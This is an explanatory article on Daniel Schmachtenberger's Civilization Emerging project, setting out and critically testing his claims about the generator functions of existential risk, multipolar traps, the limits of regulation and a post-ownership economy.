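# Civilization Emerging: Daniel Schmachtenberger's project on existential risk and civilisational design

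## What was Civilization Emerging, and who was behind it?

Civilization Emerging is Daniel Schmachtenberger's website about catastrophic risk and the long-term design of societies. Schmachtenberger is an independent speaker and writer who set out most of his thinking on the subject in podcast interviews between about 2017 and 2019. Throughout them, he argues that the man-made dangers that could ruin or end humanity grow out of a few shared causes, which he calls generator functions. In his view, preventing the dangers one by one would therefore only delay disaster, and a lasting civilisation would have to work on different principles from every earlier one. The argument later drew interest in Game B, a loose movement for a more cooperative social order. Schmachtenberger also later helped found the Consilience Project, which aims to improve public reasoning and debate.

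### The website

The site holds little writing. At the top of Civilization Emerging's *Articles* page, Schmachtenberger says that most of the content is podcasts and dialogues, and that there is "very little written work" to share on civilisation design. The largest written item is New Economics, a series of essays he planned in eight parts, of which four appeared. Civilization Emerging's *New Economics Series 4* ends with a heading for the next topic, "A Second Tier Ecology", and the words "To be continued". The series stops before describing that ecology, which was the arrangement he wanted in place of the present economy.

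The other pieces are short, and some began as Facebook notes on more personal subjects. In *Higher Dimensional Thinking*, for instance, Schmachtenberger asks the reader to picture a cylinder cut by a flat plane. A cut across the cylinder shows a circle, and a lengthwise cut shows a rectangle. Each slice is true but partial, and he thinks many apparent paradoxes come from mistaking such slices for the whole.

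*Critical Factors*, an outline in bullet points, is the closest thing Civilization Emerging has to a reference work on the risks themselves. In it, Schmachtenberger sorts the dangers into seven groups, which range from failing economies and governments through war, new technology and ecological damage to pandemics, earthquakes and asteroids. He says disinformation is probably the closest to a point of no return. He leaves out probabilities, timelines and detailed scenarios as too much for a short document. Beyond publishing, he says he aims to work with the organisations that already assess such risks and with those able to act on them.

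Civilization Emerging's home page, *Explorations on the Future of Civilization*, is mostly a list of questions. How could a world full of powerful, widely available technology become antifragile, so that shocks strengthen it? How can the first fully global civilisation escape the collapse that ended the earlier ones? How could groups become smarter per person as they grow? How could anyone adequately analyse the safety of technologies as new and consequential as artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, and then bind their development to the results, so that nobody weaponises them or releases them carelessly? Schmachtenberger is most concerned with how to bind development to the results. The analysis is technical, but binding developers to it means overcoming whatever they stand to gain by ignoring it, and his talks are largely about incentives of that kind.

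### Schmachtenberger and the dates of his talks

For much of this period Schmachtenberger's public job was at Neurohacker Collective, a company that sells supplements for mental performance. He co-founded it, directed its research and development, and hosted a podcast for it. The biographical note to one interview, *Overcoming existential risks by redesigning civilization*, lists those roles and his early influences, including the design thinking of the architect and inventor Buckminster Fuller and the complexity science of the biologist Stuart Kauffman. He had also founded the Emergence Project, which is listed beside Neurohacker in *Solving The Generator Functions of Existential Risks*, the Future Thinkers site's entry for a set of its podcast episodes from 2018. Neurohacker's supplement Qualia sponsored those episodes, according to the credits on the podcast's feed.

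Schmachtenberger described his central interest as "comprehensive civilization (re)design" in the notes to Civilization Emerging's *#36 A Republic, If You Can Keep It with Daniel Schmachtenberger*, and later as "long term civilization design" in Collective Insights' *HomeGrown Humans* (2020), an episode of Neurohacker's podcast. By both he meant finding better ways for people to make decisions together, starting with what he calls sensemaking, which is establishing what is true and what matters before choosing. He learned about these subjects mostly outside institutions and built his reputation by speaking. Cooper (2019), in *Rise of the Emergentsia*, a profile of a circle of speakers on social change, described him as a teller of "mesmerising stories" in the vocabulary of complexity science.

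The site's launch is harder to date than Schmachtenberger's public appearances. Its home and articles pages give no founding date, and the biographical notes that mention it are poor evidence because podcasts rewrote some of them years later. The Psychology Podcast (2017) released an interview with him on 30 May 2017, but the notes now introduce him as a founding member of the Consilience Project, which did not yet exist. Another listing of the same episode, The Psychology Podcast's *Upgrade Your Consciousness*, describes him as "a social engineer, evolutionary philosopher, and strategist", which looks like the older wording.

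The main talks are easier to place.

- 10 February 2017: Future Thinkers' *Phase Shifting Humanity*, an interview about a coming change in the basic structure of society. The hosts, Gilliland and Ivanova, founded the podcast.
- 16 October 2017: a second interview with the same hosts, which Future Thinkers (2017) presented as a discussion of existential risks and of systems to follow capitalism.
- December 2017: a conversation on the podcast Future Fossils.
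- Spring or summer 2018: the third Future Thinkers set, three episodes on generator functions. The feed shows no date, but a blogger recommended them on 25 July in *Neurohacking an emergent system* (2018), and Schmachtenberger refers in them to Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, which became a scandal that March, as news since the previous interview.
- Undated: Emerge's *Utopia or Bust*, on designing a civilisation that does not destroy itself.
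- 12 August 2019: The Jim Rutt Show's *EP7 Daniel Schmachtenberger and the Evolution of Technology* (2019), in which Rutt, a retired technology executive, questions him closely.

### A mostly spoken body of work

Assessing the project means working from speech, and some of the difficulty lies in the transcripts. One of Schmachtenberger's key terms is "self-terminating", which he applies to a system that destroys the conditions it depends on by working normally. In the transcript of the October 2017 interview, the word appears more than once as "self-determinating", which suggests nearly the opposite. The podcast's transcript of the February interview and the one on his own site, also titled *Phase Shifting Humanity*, differ in wording from the first answer onwards. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7* opens with a notice that it is rough and a request to check before quoting. Schmachtenberger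 introduced another talk as extemporaneous and rambling, and the listener who typed it up, in *Transcript emergence shared success and you*, mostly left his compound sentences as they were.

Schmachtenberger's ideas are also hard to criticise because they exist in several versions. *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, a short note on the Civilization Emerging site, names two generator functions. The summary of the Emerge interview has three, and the *Critical Factors* outline gives four examples followed by "etc." To show how prices hide other kinds of value, he often uses the example of an imaginary tree cut down for timber, which is worth $10,000 in October 2017 and $1,000 in the New Economics series. The price of the timber doesn't affect his argument, but the number of generator functions does matter. The biographical note that speaks of civilisation redesign describes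 the set as finite and "believed to be a complete set", and a claim of completeness needs a fixed list. No single text settles which list he would defend, so the best a reader can do is date each version and give most weight to the ideas that recur.

Schmachtenberger cites few sources. In October 2017 he remarks, without naming a study, that about half the articles in journals like that of the American Medical Association turn out within five years to be wrong or misread, and infers that someone reading a cutting-edge medical journal has even odds of learning the truth. In the outline of risks he makes the bolder claim that a solar storm like the Carrington event of 1859 would be "almost definitely existential" as things stand, because of what it would do to modern technology. By his own definition that means the end of the species, yet he offers neither a source nor a calculation. The fourth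 New Economics essay has footnotes, but they contain further argument rather than references. At the end, he credits its two main models to Forrest Landry, a philosopher he also thanks in the Rutt interview. So some of what is taken to be his system is other people's work that he has explained to a larger audience.

Conversation has one advantage over the essays in that someone can object. Rutt asks Schmachtenberger to use less jargon for the sake of outsiders, and later presents the case for ordinary democratic reform and makes him answer it.

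### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and exponential technology

Schmachtenberger explained his terms most plainly in the October 2017 interview with Future Thinkers. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out humanity, and a catastrophic risk as one that would be terrible but leave the species alive. In his example of a third world war, a nuclear war that nobody survives is existential, while one that leaves a few groups alive in remote places, under a contaminated atmosphere, is catastrophic. The show notes, reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on Designing Post-Capitalist Systems To Manage Existential Risk*, also list the destruction of civilisation as we know it as a catastrophic risk.

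The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers gave the field its vocabulary, defines existential risk more broadly. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity, either through extinction or through a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. If a few survivors of the war lived on for thousands of years but never rebuilt, Bostrom would count that as an existential catastrophe, while under Schmachtenberger's spoken definition it would only be catastrophic. Bostrom's definition is now the usual one, and "catastrophic" usually describes a risk that is very large but survivable. The distinction matters less for Schmachtenberger's purposes than for Bostrom's, because Schmachtenberger wants to prevent both kinds of risk and expects one to lead to the other. He gives the example of Syria, where drought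 drove farmers into cities that could not support them, and the shortages contributed to a war that he acknowledges had many other causes. He argues that if climate change repeated this on a world scale, an environmental problem could be the first step in a chain of wars.

Exponential technology is Schmachtenberger's own umbrella term, and its wording also varies. In October 2017 it meant exponentially increasing power to affect things, with artificial intelligence, biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics as the examples. In the 2018 episodes of Future Thinkers, he added that this power compounds because technology helps to make better technology. A better computer can be used to design the next computer, whereas a better plough grows more food but does little to help anyone design the next plough.

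He thinks such technology could lead to disaster in two ways. The first is deliberate harm, where he stresses how widely the power spreads. Nuclear weapons were at first so hard to build that only large states could have them, and those states could watch and deter one another. Deterrence gets harder as ever smaller groups acquire comparable power. The second is accident, especially with systems that can sustain or copy themselves faster than living things can adapt, and he cites Bostrom's work on superintelligent machines for this. He attributes both dangers to people's power to act growing exponentially while the quality of their choices does not.

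"Exponential" is a loose term here. Strictly, a quantity grows exponentially when its rate of growth is proportional to its size. One can check this for the number of transistors on a chip or the price of reading a genome, but not for technology as a whole, because Schmachtenberger never gives a unit for measuring the power to affect things. The weaker claim that some technologies speed up their own improvement and put great destructive power into more hands is enough for most of his later argument, and it doesn't depend on the exact curve.

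### The hard fork

Rutt opened the August 2019 conversation by saying that, of the people he followed on the future of society, Schmachtenberger was perhaps both the gloomiest and the most hopeful. Schmachtenberger replied that he calls this the hard fork hypothesis, after the software term for splitting a project into two incompatible versions. The hypothesis is that civilisation cannot carry on as it is, and will either end itself or become something very different and much better. The notes to another interview, *What's The Big Idea*, quote him as saying that the present model is "either self terminating or self transcending".

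Schmachtenberger argued to Rutt that earlier civilisations broke down, mostly from internal decay, but the damage stayed local. Today there is one global civilisation, armed with weapons of mass destruction and able to make the planet uninhabitable, so its breakdown would affect the whole world. He thinks preventing any particular disaster will not help for long because so many others are on the way. Only removing the underlying causes would work, and that would require changes so deep that they would amount to a new kind of civilisation. This is also why he is hopeful. If the changes needed to prevent extinction would also end war, exploitation and the ruin of ecosystems, then a humanity that survives will live far better than it does now.

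Schmachtenberger's account became less hopeful during 2017. In February he compared humanity to a child in the womb. Someone who had never heard of birth would think a woman in her ninth month was dying of a parasite, and he suggested that industrial growth might likewise look fatal but end in a new form of life. By October he was describing two possible outcomes, a world in which everyone wins and one in which everyone loses, and he conceded that, on the trends so far, "it doesn't look good". The later version is easier to defend, because the womb comparison shows at most that something can look ruinous and still be a stage of growth. People expect a pregnancy to end in a birth because countless others have, but no civilisation has yet made the transition he describes, and he says himself that change on this scale is unprecedented.

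Both versions leave out intermediate outcomes. Civilisation might decline slowly, collapse and recover, or get by for centuries on partial reforms that keep each danger just low enough. The collapses Schmachtenberger cites do not rule this out, since people lived on after Rome fell and built new states. He dismisses intermediate outcomes because he thinks the disaster is overdetermined, meaning that if one version is stopped, another soon arrives from the same source. His argument that there are only two outcomes therefore depends on his claim that the dangers have a common source.

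## Do all man-made catastrophic risks come from a few shared causes?

Schmachtenberger made this claim in at least three versions, which differ in how many causes he names and how much he says they explain. The most cautious version is in *Critical Factors*, the outline of risks on Civilization Emerging, where he attributes "[almost] all" catastrophic risks to the same generator functions. His examples are perverse incentives, broken feedback loops, win-lose competition multiplied by exponential technology, and short-term incentives in decisions with long-term consequences. He calls the risks inevitable as long as these generator functions remain in place.

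In his short note on generator functions, also on Civilization Emerging, Schmachtenberger drops the "almost" but restricts the claim to risks that humans induce, which he now traces to exactly two causes. One is rivalry: "Rivalrous (win-lose) games multiplied by exponential technology self terminate." The other is that the complicated systems people build consume the complex living systems they depend on. He thinks both causes stem from a gap between science and ethics. In his view, science has given people a solid theory of causation, and with it enormous power, but they have no equally solid theory of how to choose, so they fall back on game theory and try to win.

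Schmachtenberger named three causes on The Jim Rutt Show in August 2019. The new one was that breaking things is easier than building them. He also told Rutt that one could prove the three causes cover every catastrophic risk, but that the proof would take longer than they had.

The third cause is hard to reconcile with the note's claim that rivalry and the consumption of living systems produce all man-made risks. Another cause would explain something new only if those two left some risks unexplained, in which case Schmachtenberger should not have written "all". The most charitable reading is that he moved an idea from the background to the list, since the note already included the gap between power and the wisdom to use it.

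### Rivalry and the lion's advantage

Schmachtenberger calls a game rivalrous if some group can get ahead at the expense of another group or of shared resources. Animals have played such games for hundreds of millions of years without ending life on Earth, so he has to explain why humans are different. He gave Rutt an explanation that he credits largely to Forrest Landry.

Mutations strike lions and gazelles at roughly the same rate. If some lions become a little faster, they catch the slower gazelles, the faster gazelles breed, and the next lions face quicker prey, so neither species pulls far ahead. Tools upset this balance because people can improve them by understanding them, without waiting for genes to change. A chimpanzee may notice that one stone cuts better than another, but an early human who grasps the idea of sharpness can make a sharper stone. Schmachtenberger compares this to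 a lion that suddenly becomes a thousand times faster, eats all the gazelles and then starves. Tools also widen the gaps between members of one species. The strongest lion is perhaps twice as strong as a typical one, but Schmachtenberger guesses that a president's power to kill exceeds an ordinary citizen's by a factor of billions or more.

New weapons give only a brief advantage, because rivals copy and improve them. In an October 2017 interview with Future Thinkers, Schmachtenberger traced this pattern back to early tribes. A tribe that kills its neighbours and takes their riverfront gains from it, so every other tribe has to arm or lose by default. Small tribes band together against a large one, the large one finds allies too, and the alliances grow into kingdoms, nation states and trading blocs. Eventually, winning takes more force than the world can survive.

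There is good evidence for part of this. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom points out that European ships and weapons devastated the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, and that better technology probably helped *Homo sapiens* to displace the Neanderthals. But in those cases one group's inventions destroyed another group. Bostrom finds no human civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, whereas Schmachtenberger told Future Thinkers in 2018 that the early civilisations had all brought about their own end. So there is no clear precedent for a civilisation destroying itself through its own inventions, like the lion that eats everything and starves. That is only mildly reassuring, since Bostrom attributes our survival so far to luck.

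### The multipolar trap, with numbers

Schmachtenberger argues that people keep doing things that ruin them all because they are caught in multipolar traps, his general term for arms races, overused commons and races to the bottom. In such a trap, one party does something that gives it an edge now but harms everyone in the long run, and the others must copy it or lose.

The idea was already in circulation. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) described competitions in which anyone can get ahead by sacrificing some other value, until everybody has sacrificed it. He wrote that forces such as spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold these traps in check, and argued that technology would weaken those forces. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, another blogger, Zvi, counts fourteen scenarios in Alexander's essay. In one, fishermen would all gain if everyone used filters,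 but they cannot punish those who refuse.

To see how the trap works, suppose ten firms share a lake. A firm that dumps its waste there saves 3 but costs every firm, including itself, 1. Whatever the others do, a firm is therefore 2 better off if it dumps. So all ten dump, and each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7, when each would have had 0 if none had dumped.

The trap depends on the number of firms. If all the firms on the lake dump, each gains 1 when there are two of them and breaks even when there are three. With four or more, every firm loses, and the loss grows with each new firm, even though the private gain from dumping is still 2.

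Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and that people who were 95 per cent selfish might do much better. Suppose this means that each firm gives another firm's loss a twentieth of the weight it gives its own. Dumping still pays on the ten-firm lake, because the gain of 2 shrinks by only 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. It would stop paying only if the weight were more than two ninths. With more than 41 firms, however, a twentieth is enough, because each act of dumping hurts more firms. A little goodwill can therefore make a large difference when harm is widely spread, provided people can see the harm.

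Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, accept that a commons can tempt each user to help deplete it, but they warn that stories about purely rational actors have serious limits and can encourage the behaviour they describe. Firms that share a real lake talk to each other, remember what the others have done and retaliate. The ten-firm example shows how a trap can arise among parties who do none of this, but it does not show that every group will fall into one.

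### Does growing power have to mean growing harm?

In the lake example, the firms are poorer and the water is foul, but nobody dies and the firms could go on like that for a long time. Schmachtenberger uses technology to explain how such harm could grow until it ends civilisation. He argued in 2018 that win-lose games always cause some harm, that technology multiplies the harm exponentially, and that a finite world can absorb only so much of it.

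The conclusion follows only if harm keeps growing along with power, and it need not. Total harm is the amount of activity multiplied by the harm per unit of activity. If capability doubles every decade while harm per unit halves, then after fifty years people can do 32 times as much with the same total harm as at the start. If harm per unit falls by only a quarter each decade, total harm grows by half each decade and is more than seven times as large after fifty years. The outcome therefore depends on whether capability grows faster than harm per unit falls, and Schmachtenberger offers no measurements of either. Even transistor counts are a poor guide to capability, since programmers often cannot keep all of a chip's circuits busy.

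He has a reply, which he gave Rutt in another context. When engines become 20 per cent more efficient, cheaper power makes new uses profitable, so fuel consumption tends to fall by less than 20 per cent and can even rise, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. The tendency is real, but its size varies from case to case. The world has many more refrigerators than in the 1980s, yet manufacturers have largely stopped using the gases that did the most damage to the ozone layer.

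His argument is better suited to sudden disasters than to pollution, because a single engineered plague could end civilisation however safe the average laboratory had become. But even here "inevitable" is too strong. If a hypothetical risk of 1 per cent a year never changes, the chance of disaster within a century is about 63 per cent, and given enough time disaster is practically certain. If the yearly risk halves every decade, the chance of disaster over the whole of the future is about 18 per cent, which is still appalling. But a civilisation can then survive indefinitely without removing the source of a danger, as long as it keeps reducing the danger fast enough. Schmachtenberger would probably answer that new technologies raise the yearly risk faster than anyone can reduce it. He may be right, but that is a forecast, and he presents it as something close to a law.

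### Complicated systems that consume complex ones

Schmachtenberger uses "complex" for systems that organise and repair themselves, such as a forest that grows back after a fire, and "complicated" for built systems that cannot, such as a house or a laptop. He argues that civilisation keeps turning the complex into the complicated. A living tree does many jobs in a forest, but a plank cut from it does only one, and a house made of planks cannot mend itself. Materials also flow one way, from the forest or the mine to the rubbish tip, so resources run down and waste piles up. He calls these flows open loops and wants closed loops, which would neither deplete resources nor accumulate waste. Meanwhile, people push more and more energy through an increasingly fragile structure.

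This really is a separate cause from rivalry. A perfectly harmonious village could still exhaust its soil because nobody understood what the soil needed.

Arnscheidt and colleagues also distinguish complex from complicated systems, but they draw the line elsewhere. For them a jet engine is complicated because, however intricate it is, one can largely understand it from its parts. A system is complex when its behaviour arises from interactions and nobody can predict it from the parts alone. Economies, food systems and infrastructure then count as complex, alongside forests. This makes it hard to accept Schmachtenberger's remark to Rutt that humans only know how to build complicated things. People made markets and languages, without a blueprint, and both reorganise themselves after shocks. A house cannot rebuild itself, but a town full of builders replaces its burned houses all the time. (He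 could fairly answer that the builders need timber, and that the timber comes from the forest.)

Schmachtenberger's conclusion that the world is becoming more fragile is better supported than his argument for it. Arnscheidt and colleagues point to tighter global connections, a loss of diversity, and dependence on technical systems that no single person fully understands. Much of the world now relies on a few species of staple grain, which raises output in normal years but makes the failure of any one species more serious. They borrow a thought experiment in which someone leans a hundred ladders against a wall and ties them together. Each ladder is now much less likely to fall, but if any fall, they all do. The connections that make a system complex are part of the danger, so making civilisation more like a forest would not automatically make it safer. The same connections help with small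 shocks, so civilisation can become less fragile to small shocks while becoming more fragile to large ones.

### Breaking, building and showing that something is safe

In 2019 Schmachtenberger added another cause, which he bases on physics. There are far more ways for a thing to be broken than for it to work, so destroying it usually takes less effort than making it. He extends this to the way people solve problems. They define a problem narrowly and release a solution powerful enough to fix it into a world where it also affects many other things. The plough relieved local famines but also helped turn land into desert. The internal combustion engine rid cities of horse manure and brought oil wars and climate change.

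He then tried to make the point precise by telling Rutt that checking a technology's long-term safety is NP-hard, while inventing it takes only polynomial effort. In computer science, polynomial effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. To show that a problem is NP-hard, one has to define its inputs and what counts as an answer, then prove that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for a problem already known to be NP-hard. "Is this technology safe?" has no defined inputs, and Schmachtenberger gives no proof. Even a proof would not show that checking safety is impractical, because NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows in the worst case, and people solve large instances of NP-hard problems, such as planning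 delivery routes, every day.

The claim is quite sensible without the mathematics. An inventor needs only one design that works, while anyone vouching for its safety has to consider every user, setting and later combination with something else. Rutt agreed, and added that even simple systems can be impossible to predict far ahead because tiny initial differences grow so large.

Nuclear weapons scientists have made both correct and incorrect safety predictions. Before the first atomic test, as Bostrom recounts, Edward Teller wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The Los Alamos scientists correctly calculated that it would not. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not take part in the reaction. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons.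 So even when a safety question has a clear and correct answer, people may have no way of telling that the answer they rely on is wrong.

This is a difficulty for the whole project, because Schmachtenberger wants a civilisation that removes the generator functions. People can change incentives and redesign supply chains, but they cannot make destruction harder than construction in general. They can only compensate for destruction being easier, with safeguards and caution, which is much closer to the ordinary risk management he considers inadequate.

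### Is the set complete?

Schmachtenberger's own list of dangers includes volcanoes, hurricanes and asteroids, which human rivalry does not cause. These are not counterexamples to his note, which covers only human-induced risks, and the word "almost" in the outline allows for some exceptions. He could also reply that the damage natural events do depends on human decisions. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) similarly argues that a full explanation of a natural catastrophe has to include why people failed to prevent it. If governments could have deflected an asteroid but did not agree to pay for it, the catastrophe is partly a failure of cooperation. But a large enough eruption would threaten even a cooperative civilisation.

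Man-made risks are the fairer test. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort them into six kinds by how many people set them off and what those people know and intend. The table's last column matches each kind with the best-fitting cause on Schmachtenberger's 2019 list.

| Kind of risk | How it arises | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen | A few people try something new, unaware of the danger | Safety is hard to establish |
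| Accident | A few people run a risk they know about, and something fails | Safety is hard to establish |
| Malicious | A few people want to do enormous damage | Breaking is easier than building |
| Latent | Many people do something whose harm nobody has noticed yet | Complicated systems consume complex ones |
| Commons | Many people know of the harm and carry on | Rivalry |
| Conflict | Many people harm one another deliberately | Rivalry |

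The 2019 list does rather well, since every row has an entry. The two causes in the note would do worse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find that coordination problems are central to only the commons and conflict risks, and the consumption of living systems does little to explain terrorism or laboratory accidents.

Rivalry often makes the other kinds of risk worse, as Schmachtenberger could reply. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's leaders had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. But Bostrom also defines a type of disaster that involves no rivalry, in which the people in charge cooperate perfectly but wrongly judge that a technology will do more good than harm. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the planet into an exotic form of matter.

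A society without rivalry would presumably produce fewer people who would destroy civilisation if they could, but it would have to produce almost none to greatly reduce malicious risks. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people might reduce these risks by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a handful of them could destroy civilisation with a powerful enough weapon.

The table also shows that completeness is easy to achieve when the causes are broad. "Breaking is easier than building", for example, applies to every possible disaster. To prove completeness, Schmachtenberger would need to define the causes narrowly enough that some imaginable risk could fall outside them, then explain why no real risk does. He announced a proof but did not give one. In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) claim much less for their own scheme, saying that even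 an exhaustive search through it could not rule out surprises.

Avin and colleagues compare risks by which vital system a threat damages, how the damage spreads round the world, and why people fail to prevent or contain it, rather than by their origins. An asteroid, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war have unrelated origins, but each could fill the sky with dust or soot, block the sunlight and ruin harvests. A way of producing food without sunlight would help in all three cases. Schmachtenberger treats measures against particular disasters as a way of buying time, but this one would work against several at once without addressing their causes.

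Bostrom is closer to Schmachtenberger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that finds it. A black ball is so dangerous because states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Like a generator function, these background conditions lie behind many different dangers. But Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, and says that civilisation is not necessarily doomed even if it does. Schmachtenberger holds that any civilisation that leaves the generator functions in place will "inexorably self-terminate".

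Arnscheidt and colleagues offer the closest scholarly version of Schmachtenberger's claim. They argue that many of the worst dangers arise inside the global system, because competition selects for behaviour that benefits a firm or a state but may not benefit the whole. They say this is not a complete causal model. They also note that a few parties do much of the damage. Seventy-eight fossil fuel producers account for more than 70 per cent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies lead in AI. The incentives may be everywhere, as Schmachtenberger says, but for some of the largest risks, relatively few organisations would have to behave differently.

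## Could regulation be enough, and what did Schmachtenberger propose instead?

If relatively few companies and states cause much of the danger, the obvious response is to regulate them. Jim Rutt made that case to Schmachtenberger on The Jim Rutt Show in August 2019, though he said it might not be his own view. He argued that democracies could break the hold of money on politics, by constitutional amendment if necessary, and then charge polluters for the damage they do. He suggested a dozen or so powerful measures instead of many detailed rules. One was a carbon tax starting at $50 a ton and rising by $10 a year for 15 years to $200, which would add about $1.80 to a gallon of petrol. Another was a 200 per cent tax on advertising, because companies use it to invent demand.

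Schmachtenberger replied that this kind of repair is formally impossible. Unregulated markets fall into multipolar traps, so people create a state that can force everyone to stop. But the officials, judges and politicians who run the state have their own career and financial interests. An industry that would lose from a law can fund the candidate who opposes it, or threaten to move abroad. The same politicians would have to pass any campaign finance reform, and donors can hide their money behind think tanks and offshore accounts. Rutt offered some support by citing the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake tend to beat large groups whose members each have little at stake.

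Schmachtenberger also argued that states are caught in traps with one another, since a country that taxes carbon can lose business to one that doesn't. Rutt suggested a tariff on imports equal to the carbon tax the exporting country hadn't collected. Schmachtenberger answered that Brazil or Russia could still buy untaxed Chinese goods, China would keep growing, and voters in the taxing country would demand repeal. The United Nations also can't make a nuclear power disarm, and the law would be equally unable to restrain someone with an engineered pandemic weapon set to go off if its owner dies. He thought only total surveillance could prevent that kind of threat, but he expected a surveillance state to fail too, because it would innovate too slowly.

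Rutt then accepted, for the sake of argument, that there was no way out within the present system and asked what to do instead, so the two never settled the question. Schmachtenberger also never answered Rutt's earlier point about Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources.

### Is regulation really impossible?

Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, collected cases in which people had managed a commons for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed no one to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Villagers could easily check this, and they fined anyone who broke the rule. They also owned their cows and many of their fields privately, so private property did not ruin the pasture. However, Ostrom's best cases are mostly local, among people who can watch one another, and Schmachtenberger could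 fairly object that the whole world shares the atmosphere.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better test of his claim about states. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of ozone-depleting gases without a world government. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. Compliance has been imperfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The problem was unusually easy, because few companies made the gases and substitutes were available. But states did coordinate when each of them could have cheated, which refutes the general claim that such coordination is impossible.

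Carbon is much harder to regulate, and some of the evidence favours Schmachtenberger. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014 after two years, and Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge in 2025. But Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991 and now charges more than $100 a ton, although it long gave industry a lower rate to protect it from foreign competition.

The European Union has built something close to Rutt's tariff. Since 1 January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement and a few other goods have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making them. They start buying certificates to cover it in February 2027, and the charge will be fully phased in by 2034. Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad, which gives foreign governments a reason to collect the money themselves. Schmachtenberger's objection still has force, because a steelmaker can send its cleanest steel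 to Europe and the rest elsewhere. It is too early to know how much the charge will reduce emissions. But at least two of the three countries he named have moved towards pricing carbon rather than simply defecting, though not only because of Europe. Brazil passed a law creating a carbon market in 2024, and in 2025 China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium, though at prices far below Rutt's $200.

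Schmachtenberger agrees with Rutt about what a correct price would do. In Civilization Emerging's *When the System Is the Source of the Problems*, the third New Economics essay, he says that if the price of coal had included all the harm it causes, renewable energy would have been competitive from the time it was invented. The two disagree about whether anyone can impose such a price and keep it in place, and the record on that is mixed.

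His argument is strongest for weapons that a few people could use to kill millions, because regulation that fails even occasionally may be nowhere near good enough. A ban that stops 99 per cent of CFC emissions has nearly solved the problem. But if the authorities have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt to release an engineered plague, there is still about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds. Any replacement for regulation, including Schmachtenberger's, has to meet the same standard.

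### Sharing things instead of owning them

Schmachtenberger told Future Thinkers in February 2017 that a lasting economy would have to be closed-loop, post-growth and upcycling. Old products would supply the material for new ones, the economy would not need to grow to stay stable, and each round of reuse would put the same atoms into something better. Sunlight would supply the energy. In 2018 he told Future Thinkers that atoms, energy and information need separate accounts. The supply of usable atoms is roughly fixed, energy arrives from the sun at a limited rate, and anyone can copy software almost for free. He argued that because the same dollars buy all three, investors prefer software to the physical things it depends on.

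Materials can circulate in a closed loop only if total use stops growing. Suppose demand for a metal grows by 3 per cent a year and products last 20 years. Even perfect recycling would meet only about 55 per cent of demand, because today's scrap comes from products made 20 years ago, when people bought much less.

He also wanted shared access to replace most private possession. His favourite example is the shopping cart. A shop that serves 10,000 people a month needs perhaps 220 carts, and nobody minds when someone else takes one. Private cars sit idle about 95 per cent of the time, so he estimated that a shared fleet could be a twentieth of the size and still cover the busiest hours. That estimate is too low, because a twentieth is enough only if people spread their trips evenly over day and night. If three times the average number travel at rush hour, the fleet has to be at least three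 times as large, though that would still be less than a sixth of today's.

He calls carts only non-rivalrous, because one shopper's access leaves the others no worse off. In an anti-rivalrous system, one person's gain also benefits others. If a musician can take a shared car to a shared studio, everyone else gets better music and so has a reason to want the musician to have access. People would gain status through what they create, and he thought this would involve less rivalry than money because nobody can rank Dalí against Escher on a single scale. However, artists do compete for attention, because audiences have limited time.

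A shop can provide free carts because it pays for them out of what it charges for groceries. Without prices, someone has to decide how many carts to make and who gets the steel. In his classic 1945 account of this problem, the economist Friedrich Hayek explained that when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of firms use less of it without needing to know why. Schmachtenberger proposed a balance sheet of the commons, which sensors would update in real time. It could show how much copper is left, but not whether a hospital or a railway should have it. Civilization Emerging's *Design Constraints for a Viable Economic System*, the first New Economics essay, makes the choice harder by ruling out any common measure for things that are not interchangeable. Some allocation works without prices. Several countries use algorithms to match kidney donors with patients, but these allocate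 one kind of good by agreed medical rules, while an economy has to allocate millions of goods among people with different aims. In the third essay, Schmachtenberger says he has fully taken into account the arguments of Ludwig von Mises, who raised the problem before Hayek, but he doesn't explain how he would solve it.

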